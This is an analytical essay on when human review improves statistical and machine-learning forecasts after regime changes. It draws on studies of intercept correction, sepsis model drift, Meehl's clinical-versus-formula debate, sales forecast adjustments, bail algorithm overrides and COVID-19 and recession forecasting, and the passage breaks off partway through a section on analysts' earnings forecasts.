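A model that fails on the first day of a new regime will not necessarily keep failing. *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017) describes the problem in terms of *location shifts*, in which the mean of a distribution moves to a new level without warning. During the financial crisis, investment managers complained of repeated events many standard deviations from the average. Several such events in the same direction are very unlikely to occur by chance. It is much more likely that the average had moved and the events were ordinary relative to the new one.

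Most economic forecasting models produce forecasts that return towards a built-in long-run average. When the true average changes, which is called a location shift, the forecasts keep returning towards the old one, so their errors all have the same sign. In Hendry's example, forecasts from a standard autoregression for US output kept pointing upwards in 2008 while output fell. A model can describe the old regime perfectly and still forecast worse than a crude rule with no built-in average.

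However, repeated errors are easy to correct. Suppose a series has been at 100 for years, then drops to 60 and stays there. The model always forecasts the midpoint between the latest value and 100. The table compares this forecast with three mechanical corrections.

| Forecast for | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model, unrepaired | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
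| Intercept correction | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Differencing | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rolling re-estimation | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 |

*Intercept correction* adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. It overshoots in month 2, because the error of 40 in month 1 was larger than the lasting error, and is exact from month 3. *Differencing* models changes instead of levels. Its simplest form uses the latest value as the forecast. *Rolling re-estimation* refits the model on a recent window, here by averaging the last four months, and reaches 60 in month 5. Re-estimating on all past data, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues did, adapts more slowly because the old months never drop out.

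No repair helps in month 1, and each does some harm when nothing has shifted. If a sound model's errors are independent noise, intercept correction doubles their variance by carrying last month's noise into this month's forecast. So someone has to decide when to switch it on, or accept worse forecasts in quiet years. It seems to have helped during the pandemic. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues cite work by Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanović in which a form of intercept correction reduced errors in forecasting output.

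Statistical adjustment can also help a lot with forecasting extremes. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard correction to the physics model's forecasts, the share of heat records that exceeded all of those forecasts fell from 39–45% to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI models. But the corrected forecasts predicted records too often.

Another kind of repair leaves the predictions alone and corrects their stated uncertainty. A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers, such as diagnoses, that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. The program includes every answer whose "strangeness" score is below a threshold. In the online method of Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, a person proposes a list, the AI removes some answers and adds others, and the program adjusts a threshold after each case:

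new threshold = old threshold + η · (miss − ε)

Here miss is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, ε is the target miss rate, and η sets how fast the threshold adjusts. The method keeps one threshold for answers on the person's list and another for the rest. With both ε and η at 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.0475 and a success lowers it by 0.0025. Nineteen successes cancel one miss, so the threshold settles only when one case in twenty is a miss. This works for any sequence of cases, even if their distribution changes. At these settings, the miss rate over 1,000 cases is guaranteed to be within about two percentage points of the target.

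Noorani and colleagues tested the method on photographs with added noise, setting the initial thresholds on the least noisy images and then switching to much noisier ones. The adjusted thresholds stayed near their targets, while fixed thresholds drifted away and did not recover. The adjusted thresholds also stayed near their targets when people began proposing longer lists. (In the tests on medical and crime data, the "human" proposals came from a rule-based system or from added noise.) But the method needs the right answer after every case, which is rarely available in practice. And when the AI gets worse, the method meets its targets by making the lists longer. A doctor who used to receive two possible diagnoses might now receive six, which accurately reflects the uncertainty but creates more work.

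### Gradual and abrupt shifts

If a shift is gradual, regular retraining may keep a model from ever falling far behind. Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effects of data drift*, simulated this for the prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using about 113,000 hospital stays from 2018 to early 2022. They worked for Dascena, a company with an interest in such tools. Their measure was the chance that the model ranks a random patient who will develop sepsis above a random patient who won't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the scores of a boosted-tree model at the end of each simulation:

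| Simulated shift | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of patients | 0.853 | 0.874 |
| COVID-19 pandemic | 0.811 | 0.868 |
| New definition of sepsis, all records relabelled | 0.852 | 0.877 |

Rahmani and colleagues judged that retraining every couple of months, or after several thousand patients, would probably be enough for ordinary drift. The pandemic did far more damage to the original model, but the same routine repaired most of it. The change of definition, a concept shift, did less damage but was harder to repair. Retraining on a mixture of old and new labels left the model worse than no retraining for most of the simulation, and retraining helped only once the old records had new labels too. The damage a shift does to a model is therefore a poor guide to how much human work the repair needs.

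That work also depended on somebody knowing that the definition had changed and deciding to relabel the records, which is one decision by the people in charge of the system. Reviewing the system's alerts patient by patient would not have achieved this. The simulation favours the model in one respect, though, because hospitals know when an official definition changes. A concept shift that nobody announces could be much worse. Retraining is not certain to work either, since it had mixed results for a neural network in the same study.

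### Whether people fail on the same inputs

Even where a model's errors grow, review adds value only if people get those cases right. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes people and image classifiers made when sorting photographs into 16 categories. The photographs had been altered by methods such as blurring, adding noise or reducing contrast. Xu and colleagues graded the alterations by how far they lowered human accuracy, which puts a blur and a loss of contrast on one scale. They then measured how much more often two observers were wrong on the same pictures than their accuracy alone would produce.

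People's errors overlapped more with other people's than with those of almost any model. This helps oversight because the reviewer's mistakes are partly separate from the model's, but it also means that a second human reviewer adds less than one might expect. On mildly altered pictures, some models chose the same wrong category as people. On severely blurred or noisy pictures, the errors of convolutional networks, an older type of image model, had almost no overlap with people's.

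Low overlap between the reviewer's errors and the model's helps less when the reviewer also finds the picture hard. If their errors are unrelated, then f, the share of the model's errors that the reviewer can fix, is at most about the reviewer's own accuracy. A reviewer who recognises 90% of mildly altered pictures could fix up to about 90% of the model's errors on them, but if the reviewer recognises only 40% of badly altered pictures, the limit there falls to about 40%. With the most extreme alterations people were guessing, so f would be about one in sixteen. People often beat the models on heavily blurred pictures, but the models kept their lead on some other distortions.

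The models in this comparison are several generations old. Those trained on both images and text, which are the closest to current systems, made the most human-like errors across mild and severe alterations. If errors have continued to become more human-like, reviewers of newer models may find fewer that they can fix.

### Where the premise holds

The premise applies well to models with fixed parameters that were fitted to a narrow record and then meet a sudden change with no close parallel in their data. Some of the UK forecasting models were like this in 2020, and so was FourCastNet when strong storms were left out of its training data. The premise applies less well to models with broad training data, which already includes many events that would be surprising locally, and to models that people refit or correct on a schedule. For these models, e may rise only briefly, or rise less than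 the error of whatever would replace the model.

The speed of feedback therefore matters as much as the size of the shift. An airline learns its April passenger numbers in May, so intercept correction can begin almost at once. A bank may wait years to find out which of its new loans have gone bad, and until then it has no errors to base a correction on. If people can add value after a shift, they have the most time to do so in cases like the bank's, but they also wait just as long to learn whether their own judgments were right.

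## Information people have and the model lacks

A reviewer can fix a model's errors by reasoning better from the same facts or by knowing a fact the model doesn't have. Premise 2 is strongest in the second case, as with the cinema-goer's broken leg. That example comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* otherwise argued for leaving many predictions to formulas.

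### Meehl's argument

Meehl compared two ways of combining data about a person. A clinician uses judgment, while a formula applies a fixed rule, often based on counts of what happened to similar people in the past. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes the limits of this comparison. The comparison covers only questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. The clinician and the formula get the same machine-readable data and are scored on their average performance over many cases. Meehl thought clinical skill was indispensable for open-ended questions.

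Within these limits the formula can hardly lose. Put everyone with the same data x into one group, and let q be the share of the group for whom the event happens. If a forecaster gives everyone in the group the probability p, the average squared error is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Nobody who has only x to go on can avoid the q(1 − q) part of the error. The rest, (p − q)², arises when the prediction p differs from the group's actual rate q. Counting past cases gives a good estimate of q as long as new cases resemble old ones, so a clinician with the same data can do little better than the formula. Recht notes that if the new outcomes are nothing like the old ones, neither the clinician nor the formula can predict them well.

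This argument doesn't apply to a broken leg, because the leg isn't part of x. A clinician who knows about it is right to lower the formula's 90% to nearly zero, and Meehl accepted that people can notice such things. But he insisted on counting how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different, and on ignoring them if the formula still has the better record.

In the 1957 paper *When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?*, Meehl explained why a broken leg is such a good reason to override a formula's prediction that someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who checks can confirm the injury, it keeps nearly everybody at home whatever their age or taste in films, and the inference needs no disputed theory. A therapist's sense that a patient is "secretly ready to change" has none of these properties. Meehl advised overruling the formula when the situation is as clear as a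 broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to override find too many exceptions and therefore make more wrong corrections than right ones.

Suppose an observer lowers a formula's prediction from 90% to zero on seeing what looks like a broken leg. The squared error falls from 0.81 to 0 if the leg is broken, but the expected squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.90 if it isn't. Both changes are 0.81, so overriding the formula reduces the expected error only if more than half of the legs that look broken really are.

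Suppose the observer spots every real broken leg but also sees one in 1% of healthy people. In an ordinary winter, when one cinema-goer in 1,000 has a broken leg, the observer makes one right override and about ten wrong ones per 1,000 people, and so does harm. In the icy winter described earlier, when one person in ten has a broken leg, the same observer makes 100 right overrides and 9 wrong ones per 1,000.

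This supports the common view that human oversight adds most value when conditions change. When a fact the model lacks becomes common, a moderately careful observer whose overrides used to do harm can become very useful, but only if false sightings stay rare. If everyone has heard about the ice and the observer starts to see a broken leg in more than about 11% of healthy people, the overrides do harm again.

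### Clinicians against formulas

The oldest study in Meehl's book, as Recht retells it, concerned parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist, gave each prisoner one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and added up the points. The score's predictions of success were right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for everyone.

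Later studies mostly found the same. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and clinicians in 6–16%, with the rest close to a tie. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas. In a 2006 collection of 48 comparisons, which Recht also describes, formulas were ahead in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

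The few studies in which clinicians beat the formula are the most relevant to premise 2. In a 1996 discussion of the same 136 studies, Grove and Meehl attributed these results partly to chance and partly to clinicians having received more data than the formula. The second explanation is consistent with premise 2. However, Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, where one might expect them to notice what a formula misses. Extra information can evidently lower accuracy if people give it too much weight.

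These studies compare a person's predictions with a formula's, so they provide little evidence about someone who sees the formula's output and changes it only occasionally. Such a person could in principle keep the formula's accuracy in ordinary cases and correct it when they have information it lacks, such as that someone has broken a leg. Companies have tried this on a large scale.

### Sales forecasts

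A company that sells hundreds of products usually uses software to forecast demand for each one from past sales. Planners then meet to review the forecasts and change some of them. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

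*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail. Three of the companies were manufacturers of drugs, food and household products, and they forecast monthly. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. Planners changed 61% to 92% of the manufacturers' forecasts, but only 8% and 14% of those in the retailer's two product groups. The table shows the absolute error, as a percentage of actual sales, for the forecasts they changed.

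| Forecasts changed | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 47% | 27% | 21% | 16% |
| Retailer, upward | 32% | 65% | 21% | 43% |
| Retailer, downward | 41% | 29% | 25% | 21% |

These groups depend on what planners decided before they knew the sales, so the comparison does not select cases by their outcome. But it exaggerates the harm from upward changes, because the error is a percentage of actual sales. A forecast of 100 when sales are 50 counts as an error of 100%, while a forecast of 50 when sales are 100 counts as 50%. The medians are less sensitive to this. At the manufacturers, the typical upward change helped slightly, but a minority of large overestimates raised the average error. At the retailer, upward changes doubled both the average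 and the median error.

Many of the harmful changes went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues split the changes at the median size, assuming that planners make large changes only when they think their information is reliable. Large changes were in the right direction more often than small ones. At the retailer, 61% of large upward changes were in the right direction, against 36% of small ones, which is worse than chance. For downward changes the figures were 82% and 77%. At the manufacturers they were 74% and 55% for upward changes, and 79% and 63% for downward ones. Fildes and colleagues blame optimism for the difference between upward and downward changes. The meetings included sales and marketing staff, who might well expect too much of their own promotions.

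Some of the successes may be due to poor software rather than people's knowledge of the market. At the retailer, a forecast that just repeated the latest sales figure was more accurate than both the software and the planners. A better model might therefore have removed much of the planners' value.

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, give four reasons why managers change forecasts. They may know of a coming event, such as a strike or a rival's new product. They may want the forecast to match a budget or a target from senior management. They may want to feel that the forecast is theirs, or they may see a pattern in noise. Only knowledge of a coming event gives the forecast information the model lacks.

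The same work has a useful measure of a single change:

β = (adjusted forecast − model's forecast) / (actual value − model's forecast)

A β of 1 means that the adjustment removed the model's error entirely. Any value between 0 and 2 improves the forecast, and anything outside that range makes it worse. Suppose the model forecasts sales of 100 and the company sells 140. Raising the forecast to any figure below 180 makes it more accurate, while lowering it at all makes it less accurate. A planner who knows the direction can therefore be far off on the size and still improve the forecast. Planners can usually tell the direction from a definite fact, such as a promotion that starts on Monday, but often can't from a vague feeling about the market.

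Halving every change would therefore never make a helpful one harmful. It would also make changes that were between two and four times too large helpful instead of harmful, but it would reduce the gain from those that were about right.

### Car parts

The evidence on sales forecasts comes from ordinary business records, in which planners choose which forecasts to change. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) had the advantage of an experiment, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. An American car parts retailer used a tool that recommended products to remove from particular stores. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. For a year, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others, which it chose at random.

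The buyers' overrides reduced profits by 5.77% overall. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), overrides raised profits by more than 23% on products new to the market, for which the tool had little sales history. They lowered profits on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers had information about new parts that was unavailable to the tool. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts from a dealer, who gets them from the original manufacturer. The suppliers therefore learn early which parts are in demand, and the researchers heard in interviews that buyers often talk to these suppliers.

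This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Every override meant keeping a product, so buyers who knew nothing about a particular product but were patient with all new ones could have produced the same gain. If so, the retailer could get that gain from a rule that stops the tool from dropping any new product for a year. To show that the buyers had private information, an experiment would have to compare their choices with such a rule.

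A new car part isn't a regime change either, since new parts arrive all the time and the retailer can plan for them. But the result suggests that people add more where a model has little relevant data. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, similarly reports that managers could improve forecasts by overriding them selectively when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high, but did harm when they gave in to pressure from stakeholders.

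### Bail decisions

In many American courts, an algorithm advises the judge who decides whether to jail a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 such cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm scored the risk of misconduct, meaning that a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended for release and released 54% of those it recommended for detention.

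One difficulty in scoring these overrides is that a judge may override the algorithm because they prefer to release more people, which is not a mistake about risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

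The other difficulty is that nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Because the court assigned judges almost at random, the misconduct rate among those defendants is close to the rate for all low-score defendants. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from these judges to estimate the missing outcomes.

At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better.

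The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar in the data available to it. They were no more experienced, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues infer that the successful judges did better because of how they used information that the algorithm didn't take as input. In a survey about money bail, the successful judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs that court staff had noted in the file.

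The less successful judges also overreacted to news. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct. A judge in that position may mistake one bad case for a change in conditions and believe that the streets have become more dangerous.

The estimates are too imprecise to identify the best judges reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, so it would be hard to let only those judges override. An organisation with fewer cases, or one whose conditions have just changed, would find it even harder to identify its best decision-makers.

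### Facts and noise

In all three settings, people seem to help when they act on a definite fact that bears on the outcome and to do harm when they react to noise. Laboratory experiments described by Fildes and colleagues support this reading. People with no extra information still adjusted forecasts because they saw patterns in random variation, and their changes made the forecasts worse. In one experiment, they kept adjusting even though the screen showed that the changes were costing them money. When participants had reliable information about an event that the model had missed, their adjustments usually helped, unless noise hid the event's effect.

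The field studies are weaker evidence for the same pattern, because none of them recorded the reason for each override and checked it. The size of a planner's change only roughly indicates how good the planner's information was, and a survey of what judges consider important may not describe what they do late in the evening with many cases waiting. Recording reasons would allow the check Meehl wanted. If planners had to write "customer has cancelled the contract" or "demand feels weak", their company could learn within a year which kind of reason was worth acting on.

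The studies mostly cover ordinary business and court work. The bail data stop in March 2020, when the city suspended the algorithm because the pandemic had ended the in-person interviews it depended on. The studies show that some people have useful private information in normal times, but they don't establish whether people have more of it, or use it better, after conditions change.

### Whether expertise survives a change

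*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives one reason for doubt. It concludes that people can develop skilled intuition only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what follows, and if they have had a good chance to learn those regularities through long practice and quick, clear feedback. The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying its successes.

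Klein's research on fire commanders shows how such intuition works. The commanders seldom compared options. They recognised the kind of fire they faced from more than a decade of experience, thought of one course of action, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it wouldn't, they modified it or thought of another. Similarly, nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how.

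If intuition is recognizing familiar patterns, a change in conditions can make it out of date, just as it does a model. Suppose a city's builders switch to a new material that gives way with little warning. Fire commanders who have learned to listen for creaking timber will stay inside burning buildings too long, and they may feel as sure as ever. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A commander's unease about a strange fire may be worth heeding, but a lack of unease is little evidence that the building is safe.

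A defender of premise 2 can reply that people also know why things happen, and this knowledge may still hold when the patterns change. The commander who understands that heat weakens whatever is holding up the floor can apply this to a new material. Airline planners in March 2020 had never seen the world's borders close, but they could work out that passengers who can't enter a country won't fly there. Similarly, Meehl's inference from a broken leg to a missed film depends on how people walk, so it would still hold if the cinemas changed what they were showing.

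I find this reply convincing for the direction of an effect and much less so for its size or duration.

The planner could tell that April would be nearly empty, but could not tell from the same reasoning when passengers would return. Causal beliefs can also be wrong, which is why Meehl wanted the inference not to depend on a disputed theory.

### Giving the model the missing fact

If people's advantage over a model is that they know a fact it lacks, an organisation can give the model that fact. Meehl separated collecting information from combining it. As Recht explains, Meehl accepted that a clinician might have to observe and record a patient's behaviour, but a formula could still combine the records. The clinician then helps by supplying information, without overriding the formula's result.

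The bail court could do some of this immediately. Its judges generally decide before the hearing, from a written report, so most of the information the algorithm lacks is already on paper. Court staff note warning signs in about 10% of cases, and Angelova and colleagues found that these signs predict misconduct. Adding them to the algorithm's inputs might capture part of the best judges' advantage and apply it to every defendant. George Mason University describes a similar proposal for the car-parts retailer, so far untested, in which buyers choose the products to stock and the tool decides which stores get them.

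Even intuition can sometimes be turned into inputs for a model. By asking the nurses about particular incidents, researchers identified the cues the nurses had been using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein report that these cues went into a training programme for new nurses, and a model could use them too.

Petropoulos and colleagues point out that companies often have too little data on special events to model them, which leaves judgment as the only workable method. Model builders also cannot create an input for every rare fact in advance.

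A regime change is harder to handle because the model may have no past data on its effect. Suppose the airline had given its model an input for closed borders in March 2020. That input would have been zero in all 120 months of past data, so the model could not have estimated how much a closure reduces travel. The planner would have had to estimate the effect as well as report the closure. After several months of closures, the model could begin to estimate the effect from new data. The planner's advantage is therefore largest in those first months, when the planner must rely on causal reasoning and has no feedback yet to correct it.

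Language models may shorten even that period. Recht notes that they can process detailed health records, so the range of data machines can use keeps growing. A language model with access to the news can also use reports of border closures to predict that few people will fly. The planner's advantage would then be mainly information that nobody has written down, such as a supplier's remark over a drink.

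## Human and model forecasts at turning points

In March 2020, an airline planner who read the news could forecast April better than a model fitted to past passenger numbers. Researchers have compared people with models at many other turning points, including recessions, epidemic waves, company crises and artificial shifts in laboratory experiments. Much of the apparent contradiction between their results disappears if we distinguish between foreseeing a turn before it shows in the data, adapting quickly once it does, and judging the size of the change.

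A forecaster can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose a product has sold 100 units a month for years, then sales fall to 60 and stay there.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | |
| Planner who foresees a small fall and adjusts slowly | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| Planner who misses the fall and adapts at once | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

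The planner who predicted the fall had the larger total error because their forecasts were too high in all four months. Correctly predicting a turning point is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

Most of the studies set people against a model, so few of them come close to measuring value added.

### What people know besides the series

O'Connor, Remus and Griggs tested the common view in *Judgemental forecasting in times of change* (1993). They compared people's forecasts with those of simple statistical models on ten series that combined five different discontinuities with two levels of random noise. People did significantly worse than the models in the part of the series that contained the discontinuity, and they also did worse in the stable part that followed. They seemed to change their forecasts in response to random ups and downs, especially in the noisier series.

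Sanders and Ritzman (1991), in *On Knowing When to Switch from Quantitative to Judgemental Forecasts*, had reached almost the opposite conclusion using real business time series. Expert judgment was better than quantitative methods at estimating when a temporary change would begin, how large it would be and how long it would last, but quantitative methods were better while the pattern stayed constant. A simple rule for switching from the model to judgment significantly reduced forecast error.

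The most likely explanation for the difference is contextual information. A person who sees only a line on a chart has no more information than the model and uses it less consistently. A sales manager may know that a promotion will run for two weeks from 1 June and that it raised sales by 30% last year, and so can estimate when sales will change, for how long and by how much. Sanders and Ritzman's result concerns temporary changes, which may also matter because a business schedules many of these itself. The two studies differed in other ways too, so neither isolates the effect of context. But the explanation agrees with the evidence on sales forecasts, where adjustments usually helped if people had reliable information about an event.

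A rule for switching to human judgment also needs a way to recognise when to switch. This is easy for a scheduled promotion and much harder for a recession.

### Foreseeing a recession

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts of annual economic growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell. There were 153 of these, or 12% of all years across the countries studied. The table shows how the consensus, the average of private forecasts, changed as each recession approached.

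| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund were almost identical. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference, so the forecasts also failed in recessions without such a crisis.

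The first row makes economists look worse than they are, because a forecast of average growth isn't a forecast of whether a recession will happen. Suppose an economist correctly sees a 30% chance of a recession in which output falls by 3%, and a 70% chance that it grows by 3%. The economist publishes the average, 1.2% growth, and if the recession comes, it counts as missed. In this example, the published figure falls below zero only when a recession is more likely than not, and evidence a year ahead is seldom that strong. An and colleagues also selected the recession years by their outcome, so even an ideal forecaster would have overestimated growth in them on average.

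An and colleagues found that forecasters tended to follow one downward revision with another. If they had used all the available news each time, nobody could have predicted the direction of their next revision. They may have lacked timely data or feared for their reputations, since wrongly forecasting a recession alone can be more embarrassing than missing one along with everyone else. Forecasters also underestimated strong booms, by about 1.5 points even in December of the boom year. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that forecasters lacked information, because many economic models can't generate large swings in either direction.

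### Whether models foresee more

Human forecasters have missed recessions, but finding out whether a model would have caught them requires human and model forecasts of the same recession, made with the same data.

*Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, 2022) compares human forecasts for the United States with those of a machine-learning model. The model used hundreds of pieces of information available to forecasters at the time, as well as the forecasters' own predictions, so it could draw on any private knowledge those predictions contained. Its squared errors over long test periods were lower than those of professional forecasters, executives and households. But it did not detect the Great Recession of 2007–09 in real time, and its errors then were about as large as the professionals'.

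The model's advantage was especially large during the steady growth of 2013 to 2018, when the median professional forecast was 18% less accurate than the model for economic growth and 37% less accurate for inflation. Consistent with the common view, professionals did better relative to the model in the crisis than in these calm years, but they only matched it. An organisation that had switched from the model to the professionals in 2008 would have gained little or nothing.

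An older comparison suggests the reverse. Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined American forecasts from the 1980s in a 1990 article. Most prominent forecasters ran a large model of the economy and then adjusted its output by hand. One statistical model, a *Bayesian vector autoregression*, predicted a handful of economic variables from their own past values, without manual adjustment. It forecast the severe recession of 1981–82 relatively well. In the first half of the decade, it forecast business investment more accurately than four forecasters who adjusted their models, but in the calmer second half it was the least accurate of the five.

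However, the same model forecast inflation very badly. Over the decade, the average error of the four adjusted forecasts was only about 55% as large as the model's. American inflation fell steeply in the early 1980s after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to bring it down. Forecasters could read about that policy, whereas the forecasts of a model based on past values could reflect it only after it had affected the data. The comparison can't show whether this explains the difference in errors, because the four forecasters also used different models from the one they were compared with. It does show that people can forecast one variable better than a model does and another worse during the same upheaval.

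Late data make forecasting harder for both people and models. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds to Assess Recession Risks in OECD Countries*, Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon compared five statistical methods for estimating the probability of a recession in 20 countries. All five did much better for the coming year than for the year after that. The researchers then repeated the June 2008 forecasts using figures revised later. According to the revised figures, output had already shrunk in the first quarter of 2008 in seven more countries than was known in June. Using these figures would have raised the estimated probability of recession in those countries by 15 to 30 percentage points.

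### Foreseeing the peak of an epidemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups submitted weekly forecasts to public collections called forecast hubs. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, added human forecasts to one of them. From October 2020 to March 2021, researchers and volunteers used a web page to predict cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead, giving both a central estimate and a range of possible values. Bosse and colleagues averaged these predictions into a crowd forecast. They compared it with an ensemble, which took the median forecast from the other groups' models (about five on average), and with their own *renewal model*. A renewal model estimates how many people each infected person infects. Theirs assumed that this number would stay constant, so when cases were rising it predicted continued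 exponential growth.

None of the three forecasts predicted that German cases would stop rising in November 2020. All of them overshot badly, the renewal model most of all, even though the German government announced a partial lockdown on 2 November. People who know a restriction is coming still have to guess how strictly others will observe it and how soon it will show in case counts.

Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model that takes recent cases as an input can predict a peak in deaths before it arrives. In Poland, the ensemble captured the December peak in deaths well and may have anticipated it, but the crowd did not capture it well. In Germany, all the forecasts predicted a fall in deaths in early January, two to three weeks too soon. When deaths did not fall, the crowd overcorrected and predicted too many deaths for the following weeks. The ensemble did not overcorrect, and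 it captured the decline well when it came at the end of the month.

Turning points are therefore easiest to foresee when something measurable moves first, and a model can then forecast them at least as well as a person can. When the early sign is an announcement or a rumour, people have an advantage over a model that can't read text, but the November forecasts show that this advantage may help them very little.

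### Adapting after the turn

People did better in the weeks after the German peak. The crowd was the fastest to follow the new downward trend in cases, and the ensemble was the slowest. The crowd was also the quickest to adapt in Poland. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have known about the lockdown and that testing criteria became stricter on 11 November. The testing change is useful context because fewer tests can lower reported cases even if infections stay the same, and a model that uses only reported cases can't distinguish a drop in testing from a drop in infections.

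The researchers scored the forecasts with the *weighted interval score*, which extends the absolute error to forecasts that give a range. It penalises ranges that are wide or miss the outcome, so lower is better. The table shows average scores for forecasts made two weeks ahead, divided by the ensemble's average score.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
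| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that derives deaths from earlier cases | – | 1.22 |

A few very large errors dominated the averages for case forecasts, and the crowd did well mainly by avoiding them. One would hope for this from human oversight, since it is easier to catch an absurd forecast of endless exponential growth than to improve a reasonable one.

The study also comes close to measuring the value that human forecasts add, because the hub included the crowd's forecasts in its official ensemble. For cases, adding the crowd improved the ensemble at every forecast length. With both the crowd and the renewal model included, the score two weeks ahead was 0.90. For deaths, adding the crowd mostly made the ensemble worse. An organisation that put people in charge of both forecasts because there was a pandemic would therefore have improved its case forecasts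 but worsened its death forecasts.

These results come from only 32 people, most of whom took part just once, and a typical forecast combined six opinions. The only two who submitted every week were study authors. The scores cover all five months, rising and falling phases together, so the 0.89 doesn't measure performance at turning points. The evidence that people adapted fastest comes from interpreting the forecasts around one peak in each country. The ensemble also involved human judgment, because modellers commonly revise a model when its output looks implausible.

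Bosse and colleagues also cite a study by Farrow and colleagues that goes against the common view that people add most value in unfamiliar conditions. People could beat computer models at predicting two ordinary US flu seasons, for which they had records of earlier seasons. But they did slightly worse than the models at predicting the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that had been almost unknown in the Americas.

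### Company earnings in a crisis

A much larger body of forecasts comes from financial analysts, who predict the earnings of individual companies. Ye (2025), in *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms*, compared analysts with machine-learning models in 47 countries through more than 200 economic shocks, from the Asian financial crisis of 1997 to the pandemic. The models used public data on companies and economies. Ye wrote each analyst's forecast as a sum:

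analyst's forecast = model's forecast + soft information + bias + noise

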